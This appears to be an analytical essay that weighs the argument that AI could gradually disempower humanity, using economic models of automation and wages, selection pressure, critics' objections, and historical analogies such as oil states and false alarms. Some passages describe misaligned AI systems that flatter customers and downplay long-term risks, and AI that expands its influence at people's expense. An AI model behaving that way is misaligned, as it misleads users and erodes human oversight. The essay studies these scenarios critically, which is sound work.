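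The claim that losses reinforce one another is mostly conjecture. Rich companies do lobby governments, and governments do shape culture, but the argument depends on how strong these links are. Suppose people lose half a point of political influence for each point of economic influence they lose, and half a point of economic influence for each point of political influence they lose. An initial economic loss of 1 point then grows to about 1.33 points and stops. If both figures were above one, the losses would keep growing until something else stopped them. Nobody has estimated either figure, so "mutually reinforcing" could mean a modest amplification or a runaway process.

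Irreversibility is also conjecture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people's loss of influence over important decisions as irreversible only if they permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Depending on AI isn't enough, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues' case for permanence rests largely on economic and political losses reinforcing each other. People would need political power to win back economic power, but they would already have lost much of both.

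### Labour's share of income

Economic models can at least make the claim about need more precise. Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. If AI capital K and labour L have equal weight, output is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity σ measures how easily firms can substitute capital for labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms increase their capital per worker, k, by about σ%. If firms pay workers what one more worker would add to output, labour's share of income is 1/(1 + k^ρ).

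When k is 1, labour's share is 50% whatever the elasticity. If capital per worker then rises tenfold, k^ρ is about 3.16 at an elasticity of 2, and labour's share falls to 24%. At an elasticity of 0.5, k^ρ is 0.1 and labour's share rises to 91%, because workers have become the bottleneck and collect most of the gains.

Wages rise in both cases. At an elasticity of 2, output grows to 4.3 times its old level and the wage roughly doubles, which a normal-technology author could reasonably call a success. A structural theorist would look at the tax base. Under a flat tax on all income, the share of government revenue that comes from wages would fall from half to less than a quarter, so the government would depend much less on workers. Whether workers would also have less influence depends on the first premise, which the model doesn't address.

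Knowing the elasticity would help, but past data may not reveal it. Suppose capital per worker doubles over some period and labour's share falls from 50% to 40%. These figures fit an elasticity of 2 if capital also became 12.5% more effective relative to workers, but they fit an elasticity of 0.5 equally well if workers became three times as effective relative to capital. An economist who can't measure effectiveness separately can't tell the two explanations apart, and they imply opposite forecasts for labour's share after the next tenfold rise in capital.

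Past data come from looms, lorries and software that each did part of a job, so they may be little help in predicting the effects of a machine that can do the rest of it.

### When machines can do nearly every task

In the CES example, more capital never lowers the wage. Even if capital and labour were perfect substitutes, the wage would stay the same. Wages can collapse only if machines take over tasks that previously required people, which Korinek and Suh (2024) model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define AGI as AI that can do every human task.

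Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks are complements, so doing a lot of one doesn't make up for neglecting another. People can also do the automated tasks, but they compete directly with machines when they do.

The table applies Korinek and Suh's baseline equations to an invented economy with nine units of capital, one unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. Output and wages both start at 1.

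| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

At first automation helps workers, because machines take over some tasks and workers can concentrate on the rest. The wage peaks when machines can do a little over two thirds of all tasks, and then it falls quickly. At 90%, it is back where it started. Beyond that point, the tasks that still need people cannot usefully absorb all the workers, so some move into automated tasks, where an hour of labour is worth no more than an hour of machine time.

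In this model, an official who checked the economy when machines could do half or even two thirds of its tasks would find that wages had more than tripled since automation began and were still rising. An economist who estimated the elasticity between capital and labour at the halfway mark would correctly get 0.5, which would suggest that workers had little to fear from more capital. Past 90%, however, the two become perfect substitutes at the margin. Good wage data are what one should expect whether or not a collapse is coming, so they are weak evidence for either side.

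More capital can keep wages up for a time. If the economy in the table had 99 units of capital when machines could do 90% of tasks, the wage would be about 30. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which tends to push wages down at this stage, and capital accumulation, which pushes them up. Once machines can do every task, no amount of capital can keep wages up.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race. In the business-as-usual scenario, a long tail of tasks always remains too complex to automate, and wages rise indefinitely at about the pace of the past century. Two AGI scenarios assume full automation within 20 years and within 5, a range they take from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Output grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the last scenario, a sudden wave of automation leaves a tail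 of harder tasks, and wages collapse and then recover as capital catches up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises these results, stresses that wages can fall even if full automation never arrives.

The outcome depends heavily on how long the tail of hard tasks is, which nobody currently knows. Korinek and Suh think the tail may end because the human brain has finite computing power. That is a sensible reason, but a finance ministry can't use it to work out whether the end is five or fifty years away.

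The model also leaves out politics. Its one representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When the wage in the table falls back to 1, this household is ten times as rich as at the start. Falling wages reduce people's influence only if most people own little capital, or if owning capital gives them less say than working did. Korinek and Suh's model therefore supports the premise that economies could stop needing human labour, but not the rest of the argument.

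The change can also be sudden for individual firms. In the *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) model, some industries reduce their human share continuously as AI improves, but in an industry already split between human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the human-only firms all at once. A regulator waiting for a slow decline in human employment in such an industry might see no decline until those firms were gone.

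### How competition selects

Competition can spread a practice that helps firms or states survive, even if nobody wants the overall result. This is called selection pressure. Suppose 1% of firms let AI make their investment decisions without human review and gain an advantage from it. The odds of the practice, meaning the share of firms that use it divided by the share that don't, start at 1/99. If the odds grow exponentially at a rate of s per year, the practice reaches 99% of firms after ln(9,801)/s years, or about 9.2/s.

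At s = 0.1 this takes 92 years, and at s = 0.5 it takes 18. If firms are weighted by size, s is the difference in growth rates between the two groups, plus whatever imitation adds. A growth advantage of 50 percentage points a year is hard to sustain, so a takeover in 18 years would have to come mostly from managers copying each other. That is somewhat reassuring, since it is easier to stop managers from copying a practice, by persuasion or prohibition, than to stop a more efficient firm from growing. But at s = 0.5, a legislature that began to debate the practice when 10% of firms used it would have only about nine years before 90% did.

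Evolutionary biologists usually give three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how many copies they leave, and the copies must inherit the differences. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection operates on any systems that "compete and vary", including AI agents, and that it will tend to favour selfish ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense, so selfishness in this sense doesn't require a motive. Its examples include AI systems that help people build successors that are more intelligent but happen to be harder for humans to understand.

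Firms meet the three conditions for selection fairly well. They use different methods, some methods are more profitable, and other firms copy the successful ones, if imperfectly. AI systems probably meet the conditions too, since developers build on whatever sold or scored well last time. But this shows only that selection will happen, not that it will favour traits that harm people. People do much of the selecting, as they do in dog breeding, where strong selection has mostly produced dogs that like people.

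A customer who notices that an AI system works against them can cancel the subscription. The threat of cancellation does much less to limit harms that the customer can't detect or that fall on other people. If a bank's AI system serves the bank well but slightly reduces everyone's ability to contest a decision, the bank has no reason to replace it. The selection argument is most convincing for harms like this.

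Selection is also weak where nobody competes. A benefits office won't close just because the office in the next county has automated more of its work. The parliament with the delegation bill would have to look for pressure to automate in budgets, backlogs and ministers who want quick results. These pressures are real, but a parliament sets most of them itself.

### How law changes what competition rewards

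Selection favours whatever does well under the existing rules, and a government can change those rules. Suppose a worker costs a firm 100 in wages and 25 in payroll tax, and an AI system does the same work for 110 with no tax. The firm saves 15 by replacing the worker, even though the worker is cheaper before tax. If the government instead taxes both at 10%, the worker costs 110, the AI system costs 121, and firms that keep the worker have the advantage.

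*From Firms to Computation* (2025) recommends a reform of this kind, following the economist Daron Acemoglu. The reform would tax labour and capital at the same effective rate and direct research subsidies towards AI that complements workers. This would remove the advantage AI gets from the tax system, but firms would still replace the worker if the price of the AI system fell from 110 to 50.

A government could reserve some work for people even where machines have a real advantage. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples of jobs society might keep human when machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even after full automation becomes technically possible. They also find that slowing automation in an AGI scenario could bring workers large gains, but would give up a growing fraction of output. The delegation bill would reserve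 some work in roughly this way, but to keep control of the state rather than to raise wages.

A structural theorist would answer that countries compete too. The economy of a country that gives up output to protect its workers may shrink relative to that of one that doesn't, at a rate that depends on how much growth it gives up. Suppose a group of countries produces half of the world's output. If restraint makes their economies grow 1 percentage point a year slower than everyone else's, their share will take about 220 years to fall to a tenth, which leaves plenty of time to reverse the policy. But if they refuse AGI altogether and grow by 2% a year while the others grow by 20%, roughly the tenfold difference between Korinek and Suh's scenarios, their share will fall to a tenth in about 14 years.

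International competition is therefore a good argument against a unilateral ban but not against modest safeguards. A structural theorist who wants something closer to a ban needs an international agreement and has to answer the worries about enforcing it.

### Whether abstract arguments count as evidence

Several of these steps rest on models and thought experiments, and critics of AI risk have long doubted how much such arguments can show. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the case for gradual disempowerment "one of the smarter arguments I have seen", but its author remained "very far from convinced".

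Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave one of the more careful versions of this criticism in an interview five years before Kulveit and colleagues' paper. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) summarises his view that the classic arguments about AI accidents often depended on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as optimisation power, and on toy thought experiments. He didn't think it was clear that these were strong evidence.

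Some people argued that a very capable AI system would probably do harm because most of the goals it could have would lead it to. Garfinkel compared this with predicting that aeroplanes will fly with their windows open because there are many ways for at least one window to be open and only one way for them all to be closed. But nobody builds aeroplanes by picking a design at random. To predict what a technology will be like, one has to ask whether the process that produces it favours benign designs.

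The structural argument does better by this test because it describes a process, specifying who replaces people, what they gain by it and why others follow. Evidence could also show parts of it to be false. If firms that kept people in charge grew as fast as firms that didn't, and few managers imitated the latter, s would be close to zero and the premise about competition would be doubtful.

But the later premises have the weakness that Garfinkel described, since "human influence over the state" is about as hard to measure as optimisation power. The argument also needs all five premises to hold. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, given the ones before it, should give the whole argument only about 33%. That is still high enough to worry about, but well below the confidence people tend to have after reading a persuasive paper.

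Garfinkel also tied the standard of evidence to the action being justified. He was uncomfortable with using a few recent blog posts to justify millions of dollars in spending or large numbers of career changes, yet he supported the continued growth of AI safety research because the concerns were plausible and few people were working on them. On that approach, a plausible mechanism would justify research and monitoring, but a government would need stronger evidence before it coerced anyone.

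Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text that it accepts. They founded a company, Mechanize, to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their complaint is still fair to the field as a whole, but less fair to gradual disempowerment, which has a text with identifiable premises. One reader of their essay objected to counting only empirical evidence. That rule would settle the present dispute in advance, since a harm that hasn't happened yet can't leave direct evidence. It seems more reasonable to count a mechanism as evidence and discount it for each untested step.

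### Whether aligned AI would prevent the problem

Other critics accept that AI may do nearly all the work, but doubt that people would lose control of it. The most detailed objections are in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on an online forum. It argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power.

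In the economy, people would stop earning wages but would still own the capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and competition wouldn't force anyone to give AI systems property. An owner could stay competitive by telling an AI system to make as much money as possible and never checking on it. In culture, AI might produce most of what people read and watch, but people would still decide what to pay for.

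The notes argue most forcefully about the state. Perhaps a few dozen people lead the dominant governments and AI companies. If AI were aligned, each of them could have a truthful and extremely capable adviser to warn them if they were about to lose control, and they would have strong selfish reasons to listen. There are few enough of them to reach an agreement, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish the others for breaking it. The notes estimate that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

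Structural theorists reply that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. An AI system run by a ministry or a company would probably serve that institution. Heads of institutions are often less free than they look, since a chief executive who puts anything ahead of growth may soon be replaced. One defender of the argument imagines two teams of people and AI systems. The first tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same instruction but insists that its people stay in charge. If that condition makes the second team any less powerful, the first team wins, and its people have lost control without any AI disobeying them.

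This example assumes that the weaker team doesn't survive, but the runner-up in a market usually does, and so do most second-rank countries. It also assumes that keeping people in charge is a large enough disadvantage to decide the contest. The example shows that alignment isn't sufficient in principle, but the practical danger again depends on the size of s.

Structural theorists have a stronger reply on ownership. People who live entirely on dividends or government payments have no wages to fall back on, so they depend much more than workers do on the state continuing to protect their property or pay them. Formal ownership may also give them less control than it seems to. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it.

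As for culture, if AI systems produced most of what people saw from childhood, they would shape what people later chose to pay for. The notes sketch a version of this that their author found more convincing than expected. In that scenario, many companies sell AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Truthful advice remains available, but most customers prefer the flattering systems, which play down long-term risks, and adopt beliefs that justify the choice. People who insist on honest AI become a shrinking minority.

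The critics seem right that it is hard to explain how everyone would lose power if AI were well aligned. But much of the structural argument holds even if a few people would keep it. Someone who owns little capital and holds no office would also suffer a severe and possibly permanent loss of influence if a few dozen people ruled with obedient machines. The remedy would be different, though, because a government worried about concentrated power would care more about who controls AI than about how much work AI does.

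The notes also question whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned system might govern better. 80,000 Hours likewise accepts that some futures in which benevolent AI systems run society could look like a utopia. The worry is that people could hand over control unintentionally, in a way that few would endorse if asked.

### Whether voters and owners could refuse

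People could also refuse to let AI disempower them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper that proposes giving legal form to AI-run companies, argues that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate. They could bar AI from critical sectors, limit the size of AI-run companies according to their record of trustworthiness, or require developers to train their systems in different ways so that AI systems don't all end up with the same goals. But more variety among systems would also give selection more to act on.

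In the lay summary of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues write that people would "not necessarily" notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. If voters try to use the state to protect their economic position, companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. If the companies succeed, they will replace more people and have more to spend. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

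The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes the danger worse, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that real societies contain movements, counter-movements and people who react badly to losing control, any of which could slow, redirect or reverse the process.

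Jedlička also points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction of gradual disempowerment could instead provoke resistance that prevents the disempowerment. This makes a gradual decline less likely, but Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

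The criticism identifies a real gap but doesn't show that opposition would win. Someone who relies on opposition to stop the process can't consistently object when people start opposing it. Campaigns, court cases and bills like the delegation bill are the negative feedback that Jedlička has in mind, and there would be much less of it if everyone waited for conclusive evidence of harm before taking part.

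Structural theorists want to act on the mechanism early mainly because citizens have the most bargaining power while governments still need their work and taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue for taxing AI use before governments lose all incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax is also fairly easy to repeal if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But it gives the government revenue that doesn't depend on its citizens' work, which is the condition structural theorists warn about. The tax would help only if citizens also secured a lasting claim on the money or a lasting say in how the government spent it.

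Kulveit and colleagues propose a broader set of measures, which 80,000 Hours summarises. They include tracking how much influence people and AI have in different institutions, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue progressively, strengthening democratic processes and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. But Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. This weakens the case for drastic action, since a government could accept every premise and still have no good reason to think a particular restriction would work. It does much less to weaken the case for monitoring or for rules like the delegation bill, whose supporters need only show that the state should keep enough skilled officials to take its decisions back.

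## What historical comparisons can and cannot show

Nobody can observe the future effects of AI, so both sides draw evidence from the past. Normal-technology authors compare AI with electricity, computers and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked. Structural theorists compare a future state that runs on AI with states that depend on oil revenue, and some critics of delay compare today's demands for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry. Each side uses a different reference class, and its conclusions depend heavily on that choice.

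Three tests help to separate a useful comparison from a convenient one:

1. **Mechanism.** Does whatever caused the past outcome also operate in the case of AI?
2. **Selection.** Did someone choose the cases before knowing how they turned out?
3. **Counter-cases.** Has anyone looked for similar cases that turned out differently?

A list of companies that ignored a warning and then collapsed is selected by outcome and leaves out the counter-cases, companies that ignored a warning and did well. The list can illustrate how a collapse happens, but readers can't use it to estimate how often ignoring a warning leads to one.

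### Electricity and the speed of diffusion

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power was "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who installed it gained little at first. The large gains came once they had learned by experiment to redesign whole factories around the production line, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing hiring and training.

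Part of this mechanism clearly applies to AI. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect that each industry, and sometimes each firm, will have to work out for itself how to use the technology. They had also listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals have good reason to be careful, since one tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of real cases.

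Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for the usual patterns of diffusion to apply, "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". This makes slow diffusion the default, so anyone who expects AI to spread faster has the burden of showing what makes it different.

The AI Futures Project tries to meet that burden. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but the most aggressive ones will determine the pace of adoption. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type the case into a chatbot. The project cites two studies from about 2024. In one, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in the other, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this adoption bypassed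 the institutions that were supposed to slow it down.

That is the kind of specific difference the rule requires, since nobody could have installed an electric motor in a factory without the owner's knowledge. But it concerns how soon people start using a technology, while David's 40 years was the delay before the technology raised productivity. The gap between the two can be large. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Yet most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

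At both ends of that range, the productivity gain is a quarter of the share of hours worked with AI, so an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it. If people had used the AI of 2024 for half of all working hours, productivity would have risen by about 12.5%. That is a large gain, but it would hardly transform the economy. Models have improved greatly since 2024, and better models raise the figure.

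By late 2026 more than a billion people used AI, and it wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. The AI Futures Project expects AI to have its largest effects through developers like these, governments and armed forces. The wider economy had changed much less. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor cited Derek Thompson's observations that growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Based on the history of electricity, one would expect rapid uptake with little effect on the national statistics, but one would also expect this pattern a few years before a much faster change.

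Working hours may also be a poor measure of influence. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, several news outlets reported that AI might have helped set them, because the formula resembled what four popular models suggested. The government denied it, and the AI Futures Project doesn't claim to have proof. But an official could get a formula like that in one short session, which would barely register in a survey of working hours even though the formula could affect trade with most of the world. To assess gradual disempowerment, it would be more useful to know how many important decisions follow an AI system's advice.

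Electricity is a favourite example partly because its benefits took so long to arrive, which makes it weaker evidence of how long such technologies usually take. Narayanan and Kapoor add computers and the internet, which also took decades, but they don't start from a complete list of general-purpose technologies and report how long each one took. They also mention cases where a change in the law sped up adoption. After the US aviation regulator set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones rose rapidly, and a law passed in 2000 helped online commerce by making electronic signatures valid. Some limits on how fast a technology spreads are therefore choices, and a government that feared falling behind could remove them.

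### States that do not need their people

Structural theorists find a precedent in governments that already need little of their people's work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't need to tax its people faces fewer demands for a say in return, and it can use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. They give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of authoritarian states whose investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later.

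Political scientists have tested the claim about oil, which they call the resource curse. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. Petroleum is also associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions.

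Oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dealt with this by following each country over time, so that its permanent features couldn't explain the result. They found no association between growing reliance on natural resources and authoritarianism, and many of their results suggested that resources were a blessing.

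Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. The data began in 1800, but no country produced any oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced a significant amount, so the data for most years contained almost no information about oil. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

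From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only the larger producers as oil states, the other countries' rate was five times as high.

They also showed why counter-cases matter. Haber and Menaldo had examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that 45 had either benefited or suffered no political harm, since most had eventually become more democratic. But countries without oil had become more democratic much faster over the same period, a difference hidden by looking only at countries with resources.

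Splitting data at a particular date and finding an effect on only one side is usually a reason for suspicion. Andersen and Ross had an independent reason for their split, because the nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976, and their result holds for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990. Something else that happened around 1980 and affected oil states differently could still explain part of the pattern. But the timing fits the proposed mechanism well, since oil began to hinder democracy after governments started receiving the money.

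For AI, this suggests watching who receives the income. If private companies kept most of the profits and governments still relied mainly on wage taxes, the oil states of the 1950s would be the better comparison. A government that owned its country's AI industry, or taxed it heavily enough to rely on the revenue, would look more like the oil states of the 1990s. This gives some empirical support to the worry that a tax on AI meant to protect citizens could make the state less dependent on them.

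Andersen and Ross, however, studied whether authoritarian countries became democratic, while most people who worry about gradual disempowerment fear that citizens will lose influence they already have. A government that doesn't need its people may find it easy to refuse them the vote but much harder to take it away. Canada and the United States, which were significant oil producers throughout the period and remained democracies, aren't real counter-cases because neither government came close to funding itself from oil. Structural theorists need an example of a democracy that stopped depending on its citizens, and these studies don't contain one.

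Even the most oil-rich governments have needed people to serve as soldiers, police officers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge how much this dependence matters because "we have never seen its absence". If AI could do those jobs too, a comparison with oil states would understate the danger. The comparison might also overstate it, because many of those states had weak courts and parliaments before the oil money arrived, and a country with strong ones might cope better.

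Some structural arguments overstate how badly oil states treat people. *Position*, the paper on token taxes, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about the two Gulf states. Both are fairly rich, and their governments have spent oil money on their citizens while allowing them little say in politics. They illustrate gradual disempowerment better than a poor country would, because people could lose political influence to AI while their standard of living rose.

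### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the cost of waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses history to criticise the demand for more evidence. It describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, companies promoted biased research and told the public there wasn't yet enough evidence to act. Regulation came long after it was needed.

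Casper and colleagues show how familiar the arguments sound by printing three unlabelled quotations and inviting readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's AI safety bill. The quotations are hard to tell apart. But people also ask for more evidence in much the same words when the danger turns out not to exist, so the similarity is weak evidence that the members of Congress were wrong.

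The tobacco comparison is stronger as an account of how companies can influence regulation. Tobacco companies had money at stake and influenced the research on which regulators relied, and AI companies are in a similar position. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen people who signed a prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article didn't disclose. This is a good reason to require disclosure and fund independent research, but a much weaker reason to dismiss everyone who asks for evidence. Casper and colleagues warn against treating those people as a single group.

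Tobacco differs from gradual disempowerment in the kind of evidence available. By 1965 millions of people had smoked for decades, and researchers had compared their death rates with those of non-smokers, so the industry was disputing evidence that already existed. Tobacco is therefore a strong precedent for acting on good evidence that an industry denies, but not for acting before such evidence exists.

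Fossil fuels are a closer parallel. When the 1990 paper appeared, most of the expected damage from climate change was still to come, and scientists based their warnings largely on a physical mechanism and on models. A structural theorist could fairly say that waiting for the full damage would have been a mistake. However, physicists understood how carbon dioxide traps heat far better than anyone understands how AI affects political influence. Climate change shows that a mechanism can justify action if it is well enough established, but not whether the proposed AI mechanism meets that standard.

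Casper and colleagues draw the fairly modest conclusion from these cases that governments should start with rules that produce evidence, because companies otherwise decide which evidence the public sees. They list 15 goals for such rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that gather evidence, so the two sides are close on this point.

Narayanan and Kapoor give their own list of industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including nineteenth-century American steamboats and mines, clothing factories, meatpacking plants, and early aviation. In their account, the race ended once regulators forced companies to bear the costs of poor safety. The list is useful evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety. But Narayanan and Kapoor chose industries that regulators eventually brought under control, and the public could see a steamboat explode or a factory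 burn down. They acknowledge that regulators have been slower with social media, whose harms are much harder to trace.

### The record of false alarms

A fair account of past warnings also has to include the ones that were wrong. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a volume of case studies all about warnings that governments had ignored. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found 88 alleged cases and judged only four to be genuine.

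The four cases are rather different from what one might expect:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow irradiation, which kills germs in food.

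Only the reluctance about irradiation kept a technology out of use. In the corn and vaccine programmes, governments did too much but did not restrict any technology. The list therefore contains very little information about mistaken bans.

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had already called false alarms, most of them taken from a few works on the subject, and found that the accusation held up in four. That figure is correct, but it measures how reliable the accusers were. To learn how often precaution goes wrong, one would have to start with a list of precautionary rules and check what became of each.

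The result also depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. A case counted only if a government had imposed a measure and later science gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk wasn't there. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Hansen and Tickner considered roughly another third unresolved and didn't count them as false alarms. If all of these had involved regulation and eventually proved harmless, the total would rise from four to about 33. Hansen and Tickner placed the burden of proof on people who said a warning was false, which may be sensible but explains much of the low count.

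Hansen and Tickner also excluded false alarms that never led to regulation. Fears that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism were unfounded, and vaccination rates in Britain fell, but the case didn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. They also excluded nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the common view that a public backlash severely held it back. Hansen and Tickner say that American utilities had already delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more in 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, largely for financial reasons. Historians could dispute the cause, but a definition that covers only formal regulation will miss any technology that public fear alone has held back.

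The chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which drew a sharp reply from Cox in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). Cox welcomed the idea of checking the record but argued that the criteria classed many uncertain risks as "real", for example by taking deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Cox wrote that even a nonexistent risk could pass as real under such criteria, which might explain why so few false alarms turned up. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" goes further than their evidence allows.

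A list less prone to selection bias comes from the sociologist Allan Mazur. In 1977 the researcher Edward Lawless published a collection of public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971, which he had chosen without knowing how most of them would end. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur went back to 31 of them about 30 years later, when scientists knew much more. According to Resources' review of the book, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not.

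On that record, about 42% of the warnings were false, far more than four in 88. With so few cases, luck could explain much of the result, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%. The cases are also all about health, and all had attracted public attention, so the list would miss a warning that nobody noticed and that later proved right.

Mazur found that warnings from scientists who worked in a conventional way at established institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. This finding may not apply to AI, even though many of the warnings come from well-known researchers. Mazur's scientists were mostly reporting measurements of an existing hazard, and nobody has tested whether the source of a warning also helps in judging forecasts about whole societies.

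The swine flu case also shows that historical comparisons can mislead. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed at least 40 million people. Government scientists noted that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and some believed epidemics came about every eleven years, which made one due in 1977. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines, and about 40 million people received one. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme caused some deaths.

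One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign of an epidemic appeared. A few of his colleagues discussed the idea during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. They also had a precedent for this from 1957, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before large outbreaks began. The committee used history carefully but still got the answer wrong, because its rule rested on a handful of epidemics.

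### Encryption and bomb-making instructions

Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples of government overreach are the American restrictions on encryption, which the government later withdrew, and a bill Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed in 1995 after the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who had knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

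Narayanan and Kapoor chose these cases to show that governments can overreact to a new technology, so the cases aren't evidence of how often that happens. Ordinary legislative debate also removed the worst part of the bill. That fits their view that restrictions are more dangerous when they bypass normal government, but it is also a reason to worry less about a restriction that a parliament has debated in full.

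Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a contrary case. After terrorists began to use dynamite, Americans accepted a large expansion of government surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say whether its benefits outweighed its harms, and public acceptance doesn't show whether they did.

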